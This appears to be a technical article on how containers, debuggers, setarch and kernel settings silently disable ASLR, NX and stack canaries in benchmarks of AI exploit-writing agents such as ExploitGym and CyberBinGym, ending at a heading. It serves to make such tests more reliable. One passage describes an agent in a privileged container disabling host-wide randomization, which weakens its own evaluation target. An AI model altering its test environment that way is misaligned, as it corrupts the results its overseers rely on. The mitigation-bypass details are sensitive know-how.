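# How containers, emulators and debuggers silently weaken exploit mitigations in tests of AI systems

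## Which protections are decided only when a program starts

Exploit mitigations make it harder to take control of a program through a memory-safety flaw, a kind of bug common in C and C++ programs. Compilers, operating systems and processors each supply some of them. They matter for AI safety because researchers now test whether AI agents can write working exploits, and success against a target with mitigations is a much stronger result than success against one without them. The tests use Docker, which packages programs into isolated containers; gdb, a debugger; QEMU, an emulator; setarch, a Linux utility that starts a program with altered settings; and virtual machines. Each of these can affect how a program starts. Some mitigations are applied only at that point, so a tool can remove them without changing the program file.

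The tutorial *PIE affected by ASLR* (2022) describes a C program that does nothing except return zero. The program was compiled as a position-independent executable, a file that Linux can load at a different random address each time. But every time it ran in gdb, its main function was at address 0x555555555149, the sum of a base address, 0x555555554000, and the function's offset within the file, 0x1149. The tutorial correctly suggests that gdb had switched randomization off. Cook (2010) had already shown that a process started under gdb carries a setting that disables it.

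The usual file checker, checksec, would have missed this because it lists the protections the compiler built into a program, and those had not changed. In the course notes *ASLR in Depth*, students see the same thing without a debugger. With randomization off, the sample programs load at more or less constant addresses, including the two for which checksec prints "PIE enabled".

### What the four protections prevent

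A memory-safety flaw lets some input make a program read or write memory outside the intended object, or use an object after releasing it. An old guide from TU Eindhoven gives a minimal example, in which a program copies its argument into a ten-character array without checking the length. A longer argument overwrites whatever comes next on the stack, the region of memory where functions keep their local variables. The stack also holds return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function ends, so anyone who can overwrite one with a chosen value controls what the program does next. Most such bugs at first cause only a crash. Getting from the crash to control of the program is the hard part, and mitigations are meant to make it harder.

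A stack canary is a secret value that sits on the stack between a function's local arrays and its return address. The compiler adds code that checks the value just before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary on the way, so the check fails and the program aborts. In the Eindhoven example, the user sees the message "stack smashing detected". The check works only if the attacker doesn't know the value, because an overflow that writes the correct canary back passes it.

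Non-executable memory (NX) prevents memory that holds data from being run as code. Early exploits put their own instructions into an input buffer and jumped there, which NX stops. Attackers adapted by reusing code already in the program or its libraries, which requires knowing where that code is.

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) hides those locations by placing a program's stack, libraries and heap (memory the program requests as it runs) at unpredictable addresses each time the program starts. According to the University of Virginia lecture slides *mitigate-aslr*, this defense assumes that addresses do not leak and that there are too many possible positions for an attacker to guess the right one by luck. Engineers measure the number of positions in bits of entropy, where b bits means 2^b equally likely positions.

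The program's own code is loaded at a random address only if the developer built the file as a position-independent executable (PIE), according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* documentation. Otherwise it is loaded at the address written in the file, such as 0x400000 in the Virginia slides' example. Position-independent code has to find everything by relative address or through a table that the loader fills in at start, which adds some overhead, according to lecture notes from the University of Pisa. *Linux Internals* (2025), a walkthrough of the kernel's randomization code, found that compilers on Ubuntu, Debian, Arch and Gentoo produced PIE files by default, while those on Fedora and openSUSE did not. On the first four, requesting a statically linked program silently disabled PIE.

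So PIE is a permission. It allows the kernel to move the code, and whether the kernel does so is a separate matter.

### From command to first instruction

On Linux, nearly all of this happens in one kernel function, load_elf_binary, in *binfmt_elf.c*. (ELF is the format of Linux program files.) The steps below follow an April 2026 version of that file and use the numbers *Linux Internals* gives for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

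The kernel first reads the file's headers, which specify whether the program has a fixed address or is position-independent, and whether it needs a dynamic loader, the helper that brings in shared libraries. One header, PT_GNU_STACK, specifies whether the program requests an executable stack. Compilers normally request a non-executable one. The Eindhoven guide says that a missing PT_GNU_STACK header must count as a request for an executable stack, but the current kernel code keeps a default value, whose effect depends on the code for each processor family.

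The kernel then discards the old contents of the process and decides whether to randomize its addresses. It marks the process for randomization only when the kernel-wide setting randomize_va_space is not zero and the process does not have the personality flag ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE set. Personality flags are per-process switches that child processes inherit. The decision does not depend on the program file, so it is the same for a PIE file and a fixed-address file.

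Every later choice of address depends on that mark:

- **Libraries.** The kernel draws one random base for the region that will hold shared libraries, with 28 bits of entropy, or about 268 million positions.
- **Stack.** It subtracts a random amount from the highest usable address and then shifts the result slightly, for about 30 bits altogether.
- **Program code.** For an ordinary PIE file it starts from a constant and adds another 28-bit random offset. A fixed-address file goes where its headers dictate.
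- **Heap.** It picks a starting point within one gibibyte after the program, which is 18 bits if the attacker already knows where the program is. This step has a further condition, that randomize_va_space is set to 2.

Without the mark, the random terms are zero and only the constants remain, which produces the 0x555555554000 in the tutorial. This number is two thirds of the way up the address range available to a program, rounded down to a page boundary. That calculation is probably its origin, though *Linux Internals* guesses that somebody chose it because it is easy to recognize in a debugger. According to a commit in the Linux kernel's memory management code (*mm*), kernel developers once moved the location but had to move it back because AddressSanitizer, a bug-finding tool, had the old one hard-coded. Because the constant is public and stable, an attacker facing a PIE program without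 randomization knows the address of every function in advance.

When the kernel places the stack, it also sets the stack's permissions based on PT_GNU_STACK. The other parts of the program get their permissions from the flags in their own headers. The personality flag READ_IMPLIES_EXEC can override these permissions by making readable memory executable too. The permissions protect the program only if the processor, or the emulator replacing it, enforces them.

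The canary's value comes from 16 random bytes that the kernel generates. The kernel copies them onto the new program's stack and passes their address in a list of start-up facts, under the label AT_RANDOM. The C library, which supplies the basic functions every C program relies on, then makes the canary from these bytes. The GNU version, glibc, copies the first eight and sets one of them to zero, which leaves 56 unpredictable bits, as its *dl-osinfo.h* shows. It uses the remaining eight as a second secret that protects stored code pointers. Another C library, musl, also takes its canary from AT_RANDOM, according to sigma star (2023).

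The kernel generates these bytes whether or not it marked the process for address randomization, so the tutorial's program could still have had a working canary even though its addresses were fixed under gdb. The protections can fail separately, and finding one intact is poor evidence about the others.

Before AT_RANDOM existed, glibc could get a random canary only by opening the system's random-number device every time a program started. The commit that added AT_RANDOM to the Linux kernel's ELF code quotes a complaint that this was slow. Debian avoided the delay by building glibc without canary randomization, which gave every canary-protected program the same predictable value, as dimitris (2010) recounts on the blog of the security firm Census. Anyone inspecting a program file would still have found the canary checks, because the compiler had inserted them. musl has a related weakness on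 systems other than Linux, where, sigma star reports, it falls back to computing the canary by multiplying a memory address by a constant. Without ASLR, the address would be predictable, and so would the canary.

The table shows where each protection is decided. "Emulator" here means user-mode emulation, in which QEMU runs a single program built for another processor and loads that program in place of the kernel.

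| Protection | Program file | Kernel-wide setting | Process | Processor or emulator | Tools that can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stack and library addresses | No say | randomize_va_space is not 0 | ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE is absent | Emulator places them itself | sysctl, setarch, gdb, QEMU |
| Random heap address | No say | randomize_va_space is 2 | ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE is absent | Emulator places it itself | sysctl, setarch, gdb, QEMU |
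| Random address for program code | Must be PIE | randomize_va_space is not 0 | ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE is absent | Emulator places it itself | Compiler, sysctl, setarch, gdb, QEMU |
| Non-executable stack | PT_GNU_STACK header | No say | READ_IMPLIES_EXEC is absent | Must enforce the rule | Linker, setarch, QEMU |
| Stack canary | Must contain the checks | No say | Receives fresh random bytes at start | Emulator supplies the bytes | Compiler, C library build, QEMU |

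A checker that reads the program file can detect only what the second column lists, not anything in the columns to its right. Docker is missing from the last column because an ordinary container uses the host's kernel, so the target starts with whatever setting the host has.

### The agent's copy and the real target

Tests of AI exploitation usually start the vulnerable program at least twice. In the *ExploitGym* benchmark (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent works in a container called the agent workspace, which holds the source code, the compiled program and an input that triggers the bug. The target, the copy that the agent is scored on attacking, runs elsewhere. Ordinary programs run in a second container as a user with almost no privileges, while tests of Linux kernel bugs use a virtual machine. The target's environment also holds a flag, a freshly generated secret string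 that the agent cannot reach by any legitimate route. If the agent submits the right string, it has very probably run code that it should not have been able to run, and a second AI agent then reviews the record to check that the first one used the intended bug. The agent can attack repeatedly and ask a controller to reset the target to a clean state. The software that starts the target, runs the agent and scores the result is called the harness.

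*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the workspace into two containers. One has modern tools for reading compiled code. The other has the old system libraries that the target needs, together with gdb and similar tools for watching it run. The target, called the victim, runs in its own container and communicates with the others over an internal network.

Three agents requested gdb almost 14,000 times over 300 runs, 100 for each agent. Unless an agent changes the default, each program it launches in gdb has fixed addresses. This does not affect the score directly, because gdb changes only the copy it starts. It may hurt the agent, which can come to rely on addresses that differ on the target. The score depends on how the harness started the target, and inspecting the workspace does not show how it did so.

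### Deliberate and accidental weakening

Test designers often switch mitigations off on purpose. Wang and colleagues disclosed that they did this in their main experiments, then repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses on, and far fewer succeeded. This is sound practice because readers can tell whether each result was obtained with the defenses on or off.

Wijayadi and colleagues also declare their settings. For a follow-up experiment, they rebuilt 20 targets with canaries, PIE, non-executable stacks and two further forms of hardening. These are all properties of the program file, and PIE achieves nothing unless the victim's kernel also randomizes addresses. The kernel apparently did. In one successful attack, the agent had to open many connections because some uncertainty about addresses remained, and on another task the agent reported a new canary with each connection. This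 is evidence that the run-time half of the protection was working, but it comes only from what the agents happened to try.

A protection can be weakened by accident. The test's designers believe it is on, and the program file is consistent with that, but the running target lacks it. For example, the wiki for GCC, the GNU compiler, explains how to turn off ASLR for a whole machine by adding a line to a configuration file, which makes compiler bugs easier to reproduce. The line stays in effect after the debugging is over, so any later test on that machine runs with the same setting. Ordinary software can also try to turn off ASLR without the user requesting it. The forum post *The `personality` function behaves weird in docker for 32-bit binaries* mentions that Google's benchmark library, which programmers use to time their code, tries to disable ASLR for its own process.

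Many accidental losses of protection are visible in the program's file, which makes them easier to find and fix. A 2026 bug report to Red Hat concerns catatonit, the small program that by default runs first in containers under Podman, a Docker alternative, on Red Hat's current Linux release. The package shipped without PIE and without a stack canary. A single command that prints the file's headers showed the missing PIE, and rebuilding the package with the right options would fix it. Inspecting the file this way can't reveal a protection lost when the program starts, because the file itself was built correctly.

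Deliberately disabling a protection for one test can also disable it accidentally for another. Wang and colleagues write that they toggle ASLR "at the OS level", which could mean the personality flag of a single process or the setting for the whole kernel. The flag affects only that process and any it starts, but the kernel-wide setting affects every container on the machine, including any running the protected version of the test at the same time.

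## One kernel setting shared by every Docker container

The kernel-wide setting, randomize_va_space, is a single number in the running Linux kernel's memory. Administrators read and change it through /proc/sys/kernel/randomize_va_space, which behaves like a file but isn't stored on disk. Ordinary Docker containers use the host's kernel, so they all get the same number, and no container's image can set a different one.

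### What 0, 1 and 2 mean

With the setting at 0, the kernel randomizes no program addresses. At 1, it randomizes the stack, the shared libraries, the code of PIE programs and the vDSO, a page of code that the kernel supplies to every program. At 2, it also randomizes the heap. The Linux man page *proc_sys_kernel(5)* gives these definitions and describes the setting as a policy "for the system", not for a user or a program.

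| Value | Stack, libraries, vDSO | Code of a PIE program | Code of a fixed-address program | Start of the heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, directly after the program's data |
| 1 | Random | Random | Fixed | Directly after the program's data |
| 2 | Random | Random | Fixed | A random distance after the program's data |

The value 1 exists for old software. According to *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/*, a few legacy programs, including some that use C libraries from 1996, break if the heap doesn't begin directly after the program's own data. The loss of protection depends on the target. The heap starts at the same address every time in a fixed-address program. In a PIE program, it moves with the code, so an attacker can't predict its location at first but can work out where it starts after learning one address in the program.

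The setting is almost certainly 2 on a host where nobody has changed it. In a comment on SmartOS's *lxbrand should expose ASLR via sysctl* (2016), a developer reported that 2 had been the kernel's default since 2008 and found it on all five Linux releases checked, from Alpine, Ubuntu and CentOS. So a 0 on a modern machine usually means that a person or program set it.

When the setting was 0, which turns randomization off, a kernel bug used to kill certain PIE programs as they started, as Kosina described in *binfmt_elf*. The fix was to load them as if the kernel had no support for randomizing code at all. This was the right fix, but the same programs now run normally at fixed addresses, so there is no longer a crash that could reveal that randomization is off.

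### Why an image cannot carry the setting

A Docker image is a bundle of files built by a list of commands called a Dockerfile. Docker runs the commands in temporary containers and saves any changes they make to files. People who want an image with randomization off naturally try to set the kernel setting to 0 in the Dockerfile. On the programming site Stack Overflow, in *how to disable linux space randomization via dockerfile*, Jas asked why this failed with the error "Read-only file system". Another question there, *cannot run sysctl command in dockerfile*, reports the same error while building an image for a lab.

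Daniel Walsh of Red Hat explains that files under /proc/sys let a program change how the kernel behaves, so container software makes them read-only inside an ordinary container. A program there can read the host's value of randomize_va_space but can't change it.

Even if the file were writable, the Dockerfile couldn't store the setting in the image. The write would change the build machine's kernel but no file on disk, so Docker would have nothing to save. If the image later ran on another machine, its programs would start with that machine's value.

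A Dockerfile can, however, add a line to the image's own copy of /etc/sysctl.conf, the file where Linux systems keep such settings. The line normally has no effect. A full Linux system applies the file when it boots, but a container usually starts its one program directly and never reads it. An image can therefore contain a line that sets randomize_va_space to 2 and run on a host where it is 0. Anyone who inspects only the image would wrongly conclude that the value is 2. The repair script for Datadog's *Enable Randomized Layout of Virtual Address Space*, a standard hardening rule, sets the value to 2 on a normal machine but skips this step inside a container.

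Some kernel settings can differ between containers. Linux can give a group of processes its own "namespace", a private version of one part of the system such as the network, with its own copy of the settings that belong to it. Docker's --sysctl option changes these settings. According to Docker's *Add support for setting sysctls*, Docker doesn't support changing settings from inside a container if the change would also modify the host.

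Kubernetes, which many organizations use to run containers across a cluster of machines, publishes a list of the settings known to have separate copies. The list covers shared memory, message queues, semaphores and most network settings, but not randomize_va_space. A new, experimental Kubernetes feature lets an administrator set default values for all the containers on a machine, but it can't be used for randomize_va_space, because the Kubernetes program that manages the machine won't start if the defaults include a setting without separate copies.

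### The advice to change the host

The read-only error is useful, because it is loud and changes nothing. The trouble starts with the workarounds.

One answer to Jas was to write 0 on the host, "not in docker". This does what Jas wanted, but it also turns off randomization for every program that later starts in any other container or directly on the host, until someone writes 2 again or the machine reboots. The person who answered didn't mention this. Someone else recommended setarch, which doesn't affect the rest of the machine.

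Others recommend a privileged container, which Docker starts without most of its usual restrictions. A reply to Jas argued that this was reasonable for development on one's own computer, rather than in production. That seems fair for a computer with no other use. An answer to *cannot run sysctl command in dockerfile* also recommended --privileged, but wrongly said that the Dockerfile would then work. The suggested command runs a finished image and doesn't affect how Docker builds one. It would, however, let a program inside the running container write the setting. Walsh found no read-only kernel file systems in a privileged container.

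The write changes the setting in the host's kernel, because the container has no kernel of its own, and the change outlasts the container. The command in that answer tells Docker to delete the container when it exits, but the host would keep the new value.

However, as Red Hat's Walsh points out, --privileged adds no powers beyond those of the user who launched the container. Some container software can run without administrator rights, and a privileged container started that way can't write the setting. Security-minded operators also remove most of a container's capabilities, the units into which Linux divides the administrator's powers. This does little to protect the setting if the container runs as the real administrator. Serge Hallyn noted in a 2023 discussion among kernel developers that programs running as root (the administrator account) can write this particular file even with no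 capabilities. In practice, the main barrier is the read-only mount, which --privileged removes.

### How a host ends up at 0

Hallyn was replying to a proposal by McCracken (2023), in *[PATCH] sysctl* for a build option that would make the setting read-only while the kernel runs. It was meant to stop a service with root access from changing the setting by accident. David Hildenbrand was skeptical, since root can do far worse things, such as erasing the disk. Sam James did not defend the proposal but had seen fuzzing tools (which feed programs random input to find bugs) and debuggers try to set the value, possibly without the administrator realizing. Hildenbrand then said this setting is different because the system keeps running and an administrator can't easily tell that randomization is off.

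Hallyn added that many teams already patch their own kernels to make the file read-only. Kees Cook preferred a fourth value, 3, that would turn on full randomization and lock it. The manual from May 2025 still lists only three values. Cook also found that the kernel doesn't check the range, so writing a 3 would succeed, but it would act exactly like a 2 and lock nothing. Paul Moore pointed out that administrators can already block the write, even for root, with a security policy system such as SELinux, but they have to think to do it.

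People often write 0 to this setting for ordinary reasons. Students in security courses do it so that an exercise behaves the same way each time. Arm's *address space layout randomization* recommends it during benchmarking, so that repeated runs produce the same trace of addresses. Red Hat's *How do I disable ASLR?* mentions that IBM recommends disabling randomization for its DB2 database. The text editor Emacs at one time wouldn't build in Docker with randomization on, and an answer to fommil in *building emacs in a docker container* offered writing 0 before the build as one of two workarounds. The developer who posted *Cannot disable ASLR in arm64 jobs* routinely wrote 0 on the Intel-type machines of the Travis build service. On the service's ARM machines, the same command failed with "permission denied", probably because those jobs were running in containers.

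None of these people were trying to weaken a security test. The problem comes when somebody reuses the machine for one.

How long a 0 lasts depends on how it was set. A direct write lasts until the next reboot, while the line in /etc/sysctl.conf that GCC's wiki recommends takes effect again at every boot. If someone saves that machine's disk as a cloud image, every machine started from the image will have randomization off, perhaps years later and for users who don't know about the original debugging session. An image can also include the boot option norandmaps, because the boot configuration is on the disk too. That option only sets the kernel's initial value to 0, so a configuration line that sets 2 will override it.

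A privileged container can also turn off randomization for the whole host without the test engineers intending it. They often use --privileged for other reasons, such as running Docker inside a container. The image may include a fuzzing tool's set-up script that tries to write 0 to the setting and ignores any error. The write fails in an ordinary container but succeeds in a privileged one. An AI agent in a privileged workspace can cause the same problem if it turns off randomization to make its own debugging easier, as many tutorials advise. If the target runs on the same kernel, the next copy of it will start at fixed addresses, even if the agent didn't intend or notice this.

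On a Kubernetes cluster, administrators who want to change a kernel setting that has no per-container copies must either change it on each machine, or node, individually or have Kubernetes run a privileged container on every node. Red Hat's *Namespaced and node-level sysctls* gives the same two methods for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. The second method is convenient because it applies to every node, but this also means that one mistake can reach them all.

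Docker Desktop, the version of Docker that most people install on a Mac or Windows computer, makes it harder to tell which machine is the host. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS and Windows don't provide, so Docker Desktop runs the containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The randomize_va_space setting that applies to them is the one in that virtual machine. A Mac user who follows the advice to write 0 "on the host" will find no such file, and will usually try a privileged container next. Writing 0 from there changes the setting in the virtual machine's kernel, so it affects every container in Docker Desktop until the virtual machine restarts, even if the user closes the terminal or deletes the privileged container. Docker Desktop for Linux also uses a virtual machine, so those computers have two values, and the one that the user sees in a normal terminal doesn't apply to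 the containers.

Security auditors check this setting. The US Defense Department's security guide for OpenShift requires ASLR in the nodes' operating system, under a rule archived in STIG View's *CNTR-OS-000870*. Auditors must check every node, because scanning the container images can't show whether the cluster complies. But an audit only records the setting at one moment, and it could change during a test that lasts for hours.

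### Two test suites on one host

Suppose one machine runs two test suites in Docker containers. The regression suite checks that old exploits still work. Those exploits contain hard-coded addresses, so the suite needs address randomization turned off. The agent suite measures whether AI agents can exploit PIE programs with randomization turned on.

At 1:50 the agent suite starts a target, and the kernel gives it random addresses. At 2:00 the regression suite changes the setting to 0 on the host. The running target keeps its addresses, since the kernel chooses them only when a program starts. At 2:10 the agent crashes the target and the harness starts a new copy. This copy and any others started before 2:40 have fixed addresses, so what the agent learns about the memory layout from one crash still holds after the next. At 2:40 the regression suite finishes and changes the setting back to 2.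 An engineer who checks the setting at 1:45 and 3:00, before and after the agent's run, sees 2 both times.

The kernel once had a small version of the same problem. Dobriyan (2024), in *[PATCH] ELF*, noticed that it read randomize_va_space twice while starting a single program. Because the value "can change at any moment", the two readings could in theory differ. The patch, which Kees Cook accepted, made the kernel read the value once per start. Each start now uses a single value, but two starts a second apart can still have different protections.

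How soon a target is exposed depends on how connections are handled. Some servers handle each connection by copying the running process, and the copies keep the original addresses, so such a server would keep its randomized addresses until the harness restarted it. If the harness instead launches the program afresh for each connection, the first connection after 2:00 gets a target without randomization.

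The agent suite could set the value to 2 each time it starts, but the regression suite would then fail because its hard-coded addresses would be wrong. Whoever investigated the failures would quite likely set it back to 0.

Saving the old value and restoring it afterwards fails if two copies of the regression suite overlap. The first copy saves 2 and writes 0, then the second saves 0 and writes 0. If the first copy finishes first, it restores 2, which breaks the tests the second is still running. The second then restores 0, the value it found. Both scripts have worked as intended, but the host stays at 0 after both suites have finished.

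The two suites need different values of one kernel variable, so more careful scripts won't fix this. Either the suites run on separate physical or virtual machines, so that each has its own kernel, or the regression suite disables randomization only for its own processes. Kubernetes recommends the first approach for special settings in general, with the nodes that have them marked as "tainted" so that only containers that need those settings run there. Here, the regression suite would have its own nodes, and the variable would stay at 2 on the rest.

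### What ExploitGym leaves open

A version of this problem could affect the ExploitGym benchmark, because it tests the same vulnerabilities with and without randomization. Wang and colleagues toggled ASLR "at the OS level" for two of their three groups of tasks: ordinary programs and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The problem is less of a concern for the third group, attacks on the Linux kernel, because each target has its own virtual machine and the switch there is a boot option for a different protection, which randomizes the kernel's own location in memory.

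If the researchers set randomization with randomize_va_space rather than the per-process flag, one run could have changed the randomization of another on the same host. Each agent's container had four processor cores, and the host machines had between 96 and 384 logical processors, so by that measure a host had room for 24 to 96 agents at a time. The paper doesn't say whether runs with randomization on ever shared a host with runs that had it off. The two kinds of run probably didn't overlap for any single task, because the researchers repeated a task with defenses only if an agent had already solved it without them. But one model's protected runs could have coincided with another's unprotected ones. Anthropic also ran some of the experiments, so a full answer would have to cover its machines too.

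There is some evidence that randomization was on when it should have been. Wang and colleagues report that agents got past ASLR by overwriting only part of a pointer and guessing a few remaining bits, which they would have had little reason to do if the addresses never changed. But this is evidence only about those runs. If a target in another run had lost randomization, an exploit that succeeded for that reason would still have been counted as one that worked despite the defenses.

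Mix-ups in either direction would make the defenses look less effective than they are. In a protected run on a host set to 0, exploits that randomization would have stopped could succeed and be counted as surviving the defenses. Randomization could also stop such exploits in an unprotected run if the host were set to 2, which would leave them out of the baseline.

To rule this out, a reader would need to know which of the two switches the researchers used and, if they used the kernel-wide one, whether they reserved each host for one setting at a time. Without those details, a reader could mostly settle the question from a log of randomize_va_space's value each time the harness started a target, if the log included the restarts the agents asked for.

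## Personality flags, setarch and the container filter that blocks them

The regression suite in that example could leave randomize_va_space at 2 and use the Linux system call personality to turn off randomization only for its own processes. But child processes inherit the change, so it often reaches more programs than intended, and an engineer who checks randomize_va_space will still see a 2.

### The call and the flags that matter

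The `personality` call lets Linux run programs that were compiled for other Unix-like systems and that rely on small differences in behavior. According to Linux man-pages' *personality(2)*, each process has a 32-bit value whose lowest byte selects the system to imitate and whose other three bytes hold flags that change particular behaviors. A program replaces this value by passing a new one to the call. If it passes 0xffffffff, the call returns the current value and changes nothing.

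Most of the flags matter only to very old software, but three can weaken a test target:

- **ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE (0x0040000)** turns off address randomization.
- **READ_IMPLIES_EXEC (0x0400000)** makes memory executable whenever a program asks for it to be readable, which defeats NX.
- **ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT (0x0200000)** arranges memory in an older way, which can leave addresses easier to guess.

These numbers are from a header file in the Linux kernel. The first two are easy to confuse because they differ only in the position of the 4. A process with both flags has the value 0x0440000.

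The usual way to set the flags by hand is setarch. Its -R option turns on ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE and -L turns on ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT, according to Debian's *setarch.8.adoc*, the utility's manual. The -X option turns on READ_IMPLIES_EXEC.

When someone runs "setarch -R ./target", setarch calls personality to set the flag on its own process. This doesn't change setarch's addresses, because the kernel chose them when setarch started. Next, setarch calls exec, a system call that replaces the program in the process with the target. The kernel checks the flag while loading the target and skips randomization. Since the target has replaced setarch, a list of running processes shows only the target.

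### One wrapper at the top of a launch script

A Linux process normally starts another program by copying itself with fork, and the copy then calls exec. Hutchings explains in *arm64*, a correction to a kernel comment, that the personality value always passes through fork but can change at exec. Unless the new program gains privileges, ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE also survives exec, so the flag stays with the process and reaches all its descendants.

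The GCC wiki recommends starting a shell with "setarch $(uname -m) -RL bash". Every ordinary command typed in that shell then runs without randomization and with the older memory layout. The tutorial site Baeldung does much the same but uses setarch's verbose option, which prints "Switching on ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE". Without that option, setarch prints nothing.

The same inheritance can disable a protection by accident. Suppose a container's start-up script launches an old interpreter, a log collector and the target. The interpreter saves its memory to disk and fails if the addresses differ when it reads the memory back, so somebody runs the whole script under `setarch -R`. All three services then have fixed addresses, and so does each new copy of the target that the script starts after a crash. `randomize_va_space` is still 2 both inside the container and on the host, and `checksec` still prints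 "PIE enabled".

A quick experiment could easily miss the problem. If an engineer opens a shell in the running container with "docker exec" and starts the target there twice, its addresses will differ between the two runs, because that shell isn't a descendant of the start-up script and doesn't inherit the flag. The engineer would have to examine the process that the script started, for example by reading /proc/PID/personality.

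The repair is to move setarch down the script, so that it stands in front of the interpreter alone.

### Programs that gain privileges

Set-user-ID programs run with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever launches them. One example is passwd, which lets ordinary users change their passwords. If personality flags stayed set when such a program started, any user could launch it without randomization and then attack it.

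The kernel therefore clears the three flags above when a set-user-ID program starts, even if root launches it. It also clears a fourth, MMAP_PAGE_ZERO, which puts readable memory at address zero. Tinnes (2009), in *[patch 1/1] personality handling*, proposed adding ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT and MMAP_PAGE_ZERO to the list of cleared flags for security reasons, and Linux 6.1 clears both. The kernel does the same for programs that gain capabilities from a marking on their file, as the code in the Linux kernel's *exec* commit shows.

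This protects the privileged program but not the programs around it. In some hacking exercises, only a small set-user-ID helper can read the secret string that proves success. The attacker connects to an ordinary program over the network and has to take control of it before running the helper. If the launch script starts with a setarch wrapper, the ordinary program runs at fixed addresses and the helper at random ones. Randomizing the helper's addresses doesn't make the exercise harder, because the attacker only needs to run the helper, not exploit it.

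The order of commands also matters because the kernel clears the flag. With "setarch -R sudo -u guest ./target", the target keeps its randomization because sudo is a set-user-ID program, so the kernel clears the flag when sudo starts. With "sudo -u guest setarch -R ./target", setarch sets the flag after sudo has started, so the target gets fixed addresses.

Many containers start as root and switch to a less privileged user with a tool such as gosu. Because gosu drops privileges through ordinary system calls and isn't a set-user-ID program, the personality flag survives the switch. Replacing sudo with gosu in a launch script could therefore remove the target's randomization if a setarch wrapper runs earlier in the launch chain, even though the change looks like a harmless cleanup.

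### Old files that make memory executable

The kernel sets READ_IMPLIES_EXEC automatically, without setarch, for some programs whose files lack PT_GNU_STACK, the header that specifies stack permissions. Compilers have added this header for many years, but older programs lack it and may rely on running code from data memory.

Before version 5.8, released in 2020, Linux made all of a program's readable memory executable, including the heap, unless the program's header explicitly requested a non-executable stack. Hector Marco-Gisbert questioned this in 2016. He pointed out that kernel developers had removed the flag that caused this for 64-bit processes in 2005, but a stack marking could still turn it back on. Cook (2019), in *Re: [PATCH] x86_64* revived the proposal three years later and called the flag "way too powerful" because it also affected memory belonging to device drivers.

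Cook (2020), in *x86/elf*, then ended the automatic setting for 64-bit programs on Intel-type processors, on the grounds that these processors were always meant to treat memory as non-executable unless a program asked otherwise. Linux 5.8 included this change and similar ones for Arm. The table below shows which memory becomes executable without the program requesting it. It follows the rules in the Linux kernel's *Split the old READ_IMPLIES_EXEC workaround from executable PT_GNU_STACK* and applies to Intel-type and Arm processors that support NX.

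| PT_GNU_STACK header | Before 5.8 | 64-bit program, 5.8 or later | 32-bit program, 5.8 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | All readable memory | None | All readable memory |
| Requests an executable stack | All readable memory | The stack | The stack |
| Requests a non-executable stack | None | None | None |

A 64-bit target without the header could have an executable heap on a host with Linux 5.4 and a non-executable one on a host with 5.10, even when both hosts run the same container image. Old 32-bit targets without the header lose NX on either host. This matters for tests built from historical vulnerabilities, which may need old programs.

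An engineer can find a missing header by inspecting the file, so this loss of protection is easier to detect than one caused by a setarch wrapper. But a target can also end up with executable memory when its own header is correct.

One cause is that programs, mainly 32-bit ones, can inherit the READ_IMPLIES_EXEC flag from their launcher. According to Hutchings's corrected comment, a 32-bit program on a 64-bit Arm kernel keeps the flag through exec. An old launcher with no stack header could therefore pass it to a properly built 32-bit target, and "setarch -X" would do the same. For 64-bit programs, Intel-type kernels drop an inherited flag at exec. The Linux kernel's *arm64* commit made 64-bit Arm kernels do the same for 64-bit programs, because files that didn't need an executable stack could end up with one anyway. So "setarch -X" poses little danger to a modern 64-bit target.

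Shared libraries can cause the loss in 64-bit programs too. If any library that a program needs at start-up requires an executable stack, glibc's loader makes the stack executable before the program begins, according to the glibc patch series *[PATCH v7 0/4] Improve executable stack handling*. New threads with default settings also get executable stacks. The library's authors may not have intended this, because a single hand-written assembly file without a stack marking can be enough for the linker to mark the whole library as needing an executable stack, with only a warning in the build log. A checker that reads only the target's file would find the correct header and miss the library.

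Since the patch series, loading a library that requires an executable stack into a running program fails unless the program's stack is already executable. For libraries loaded at startup, the old behavior remains the default. The GNU C Library 2.41 release notes describe a new setting, glibc.rtld.execstack, that controls whether a program may have an executable stack, including one implied by a missing header. A test designer who relies on NX could use it to forbid executable stacks.

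### What Docker's filter allows

"setarch -R" doesn't work in an ordinary Docker container because Docker applies a seccomp filter, a list of the system calls that programs in the container may use. Calls that aren't on the list fail with a permission error. According to Docker, the default filter blocks about 44 of the more than 300 calls in Linux. It allows a few others, including the personality call that setarch uses, only with certain arguments.

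The filter originally blocked personality altogether. In February 2016, *Add some uses of personality syscall to default seccomp filter* (Cormack, 2016) allowed calls with any of three arguments and left all others blocked. The argument 0xffffffff only reads the current value, 0 selects ordinary Linux behavior with every flag off, and 8 makes a 64-bit machine report a 32-bit processor type to support 32-bit software.

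Campbell later added 0x20000 and 0x20008 in *seccomp*, which are 0 and 8 with an extra flag. The flag makes the kernel report a version number beginning with 2.6, because some old programs break on higher ones. The default filter in containerd, which Docker and many Kubernetes clusters use to run containers, allows the same five values.

The filter compares the whole number with five allowed values, so it blocks ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE without a separate rule. Neither 0x0040000, the flag alone, nor 0x0040008, the flag combined with 32-bit behavior, is one of the five. A program in the container can therefore pass 0 to turn randomization back on for whatever it starts next, but it can't turn randomization off.

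Cormack's reasons for restricting the call were that it can disable ASLR and that it can switch on poorly supported emulations in which people had found security flaws. Docker's documentation mentions only the emulation of BSD, another Unix-like system, and describes it as "Not inherently dangerous". (The Linux manual lists BSD emulation as having no effect.) An engineer who read Docker's documentation before removing the filter would not learn that the filter also stops programs from disabling address randomization.

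The filter also doesn't stop stack headers from making memory executable. The kernel sets READ_IMPLIES_EXEC for an old file without any program calling personality, so there is no call to block. When glibc makes a stack executable, it uses mprotect, which changes memory permissions. Containerd's filter allows mprotect with any arguments, and many programs would fail without it.

### How containers lose the filter

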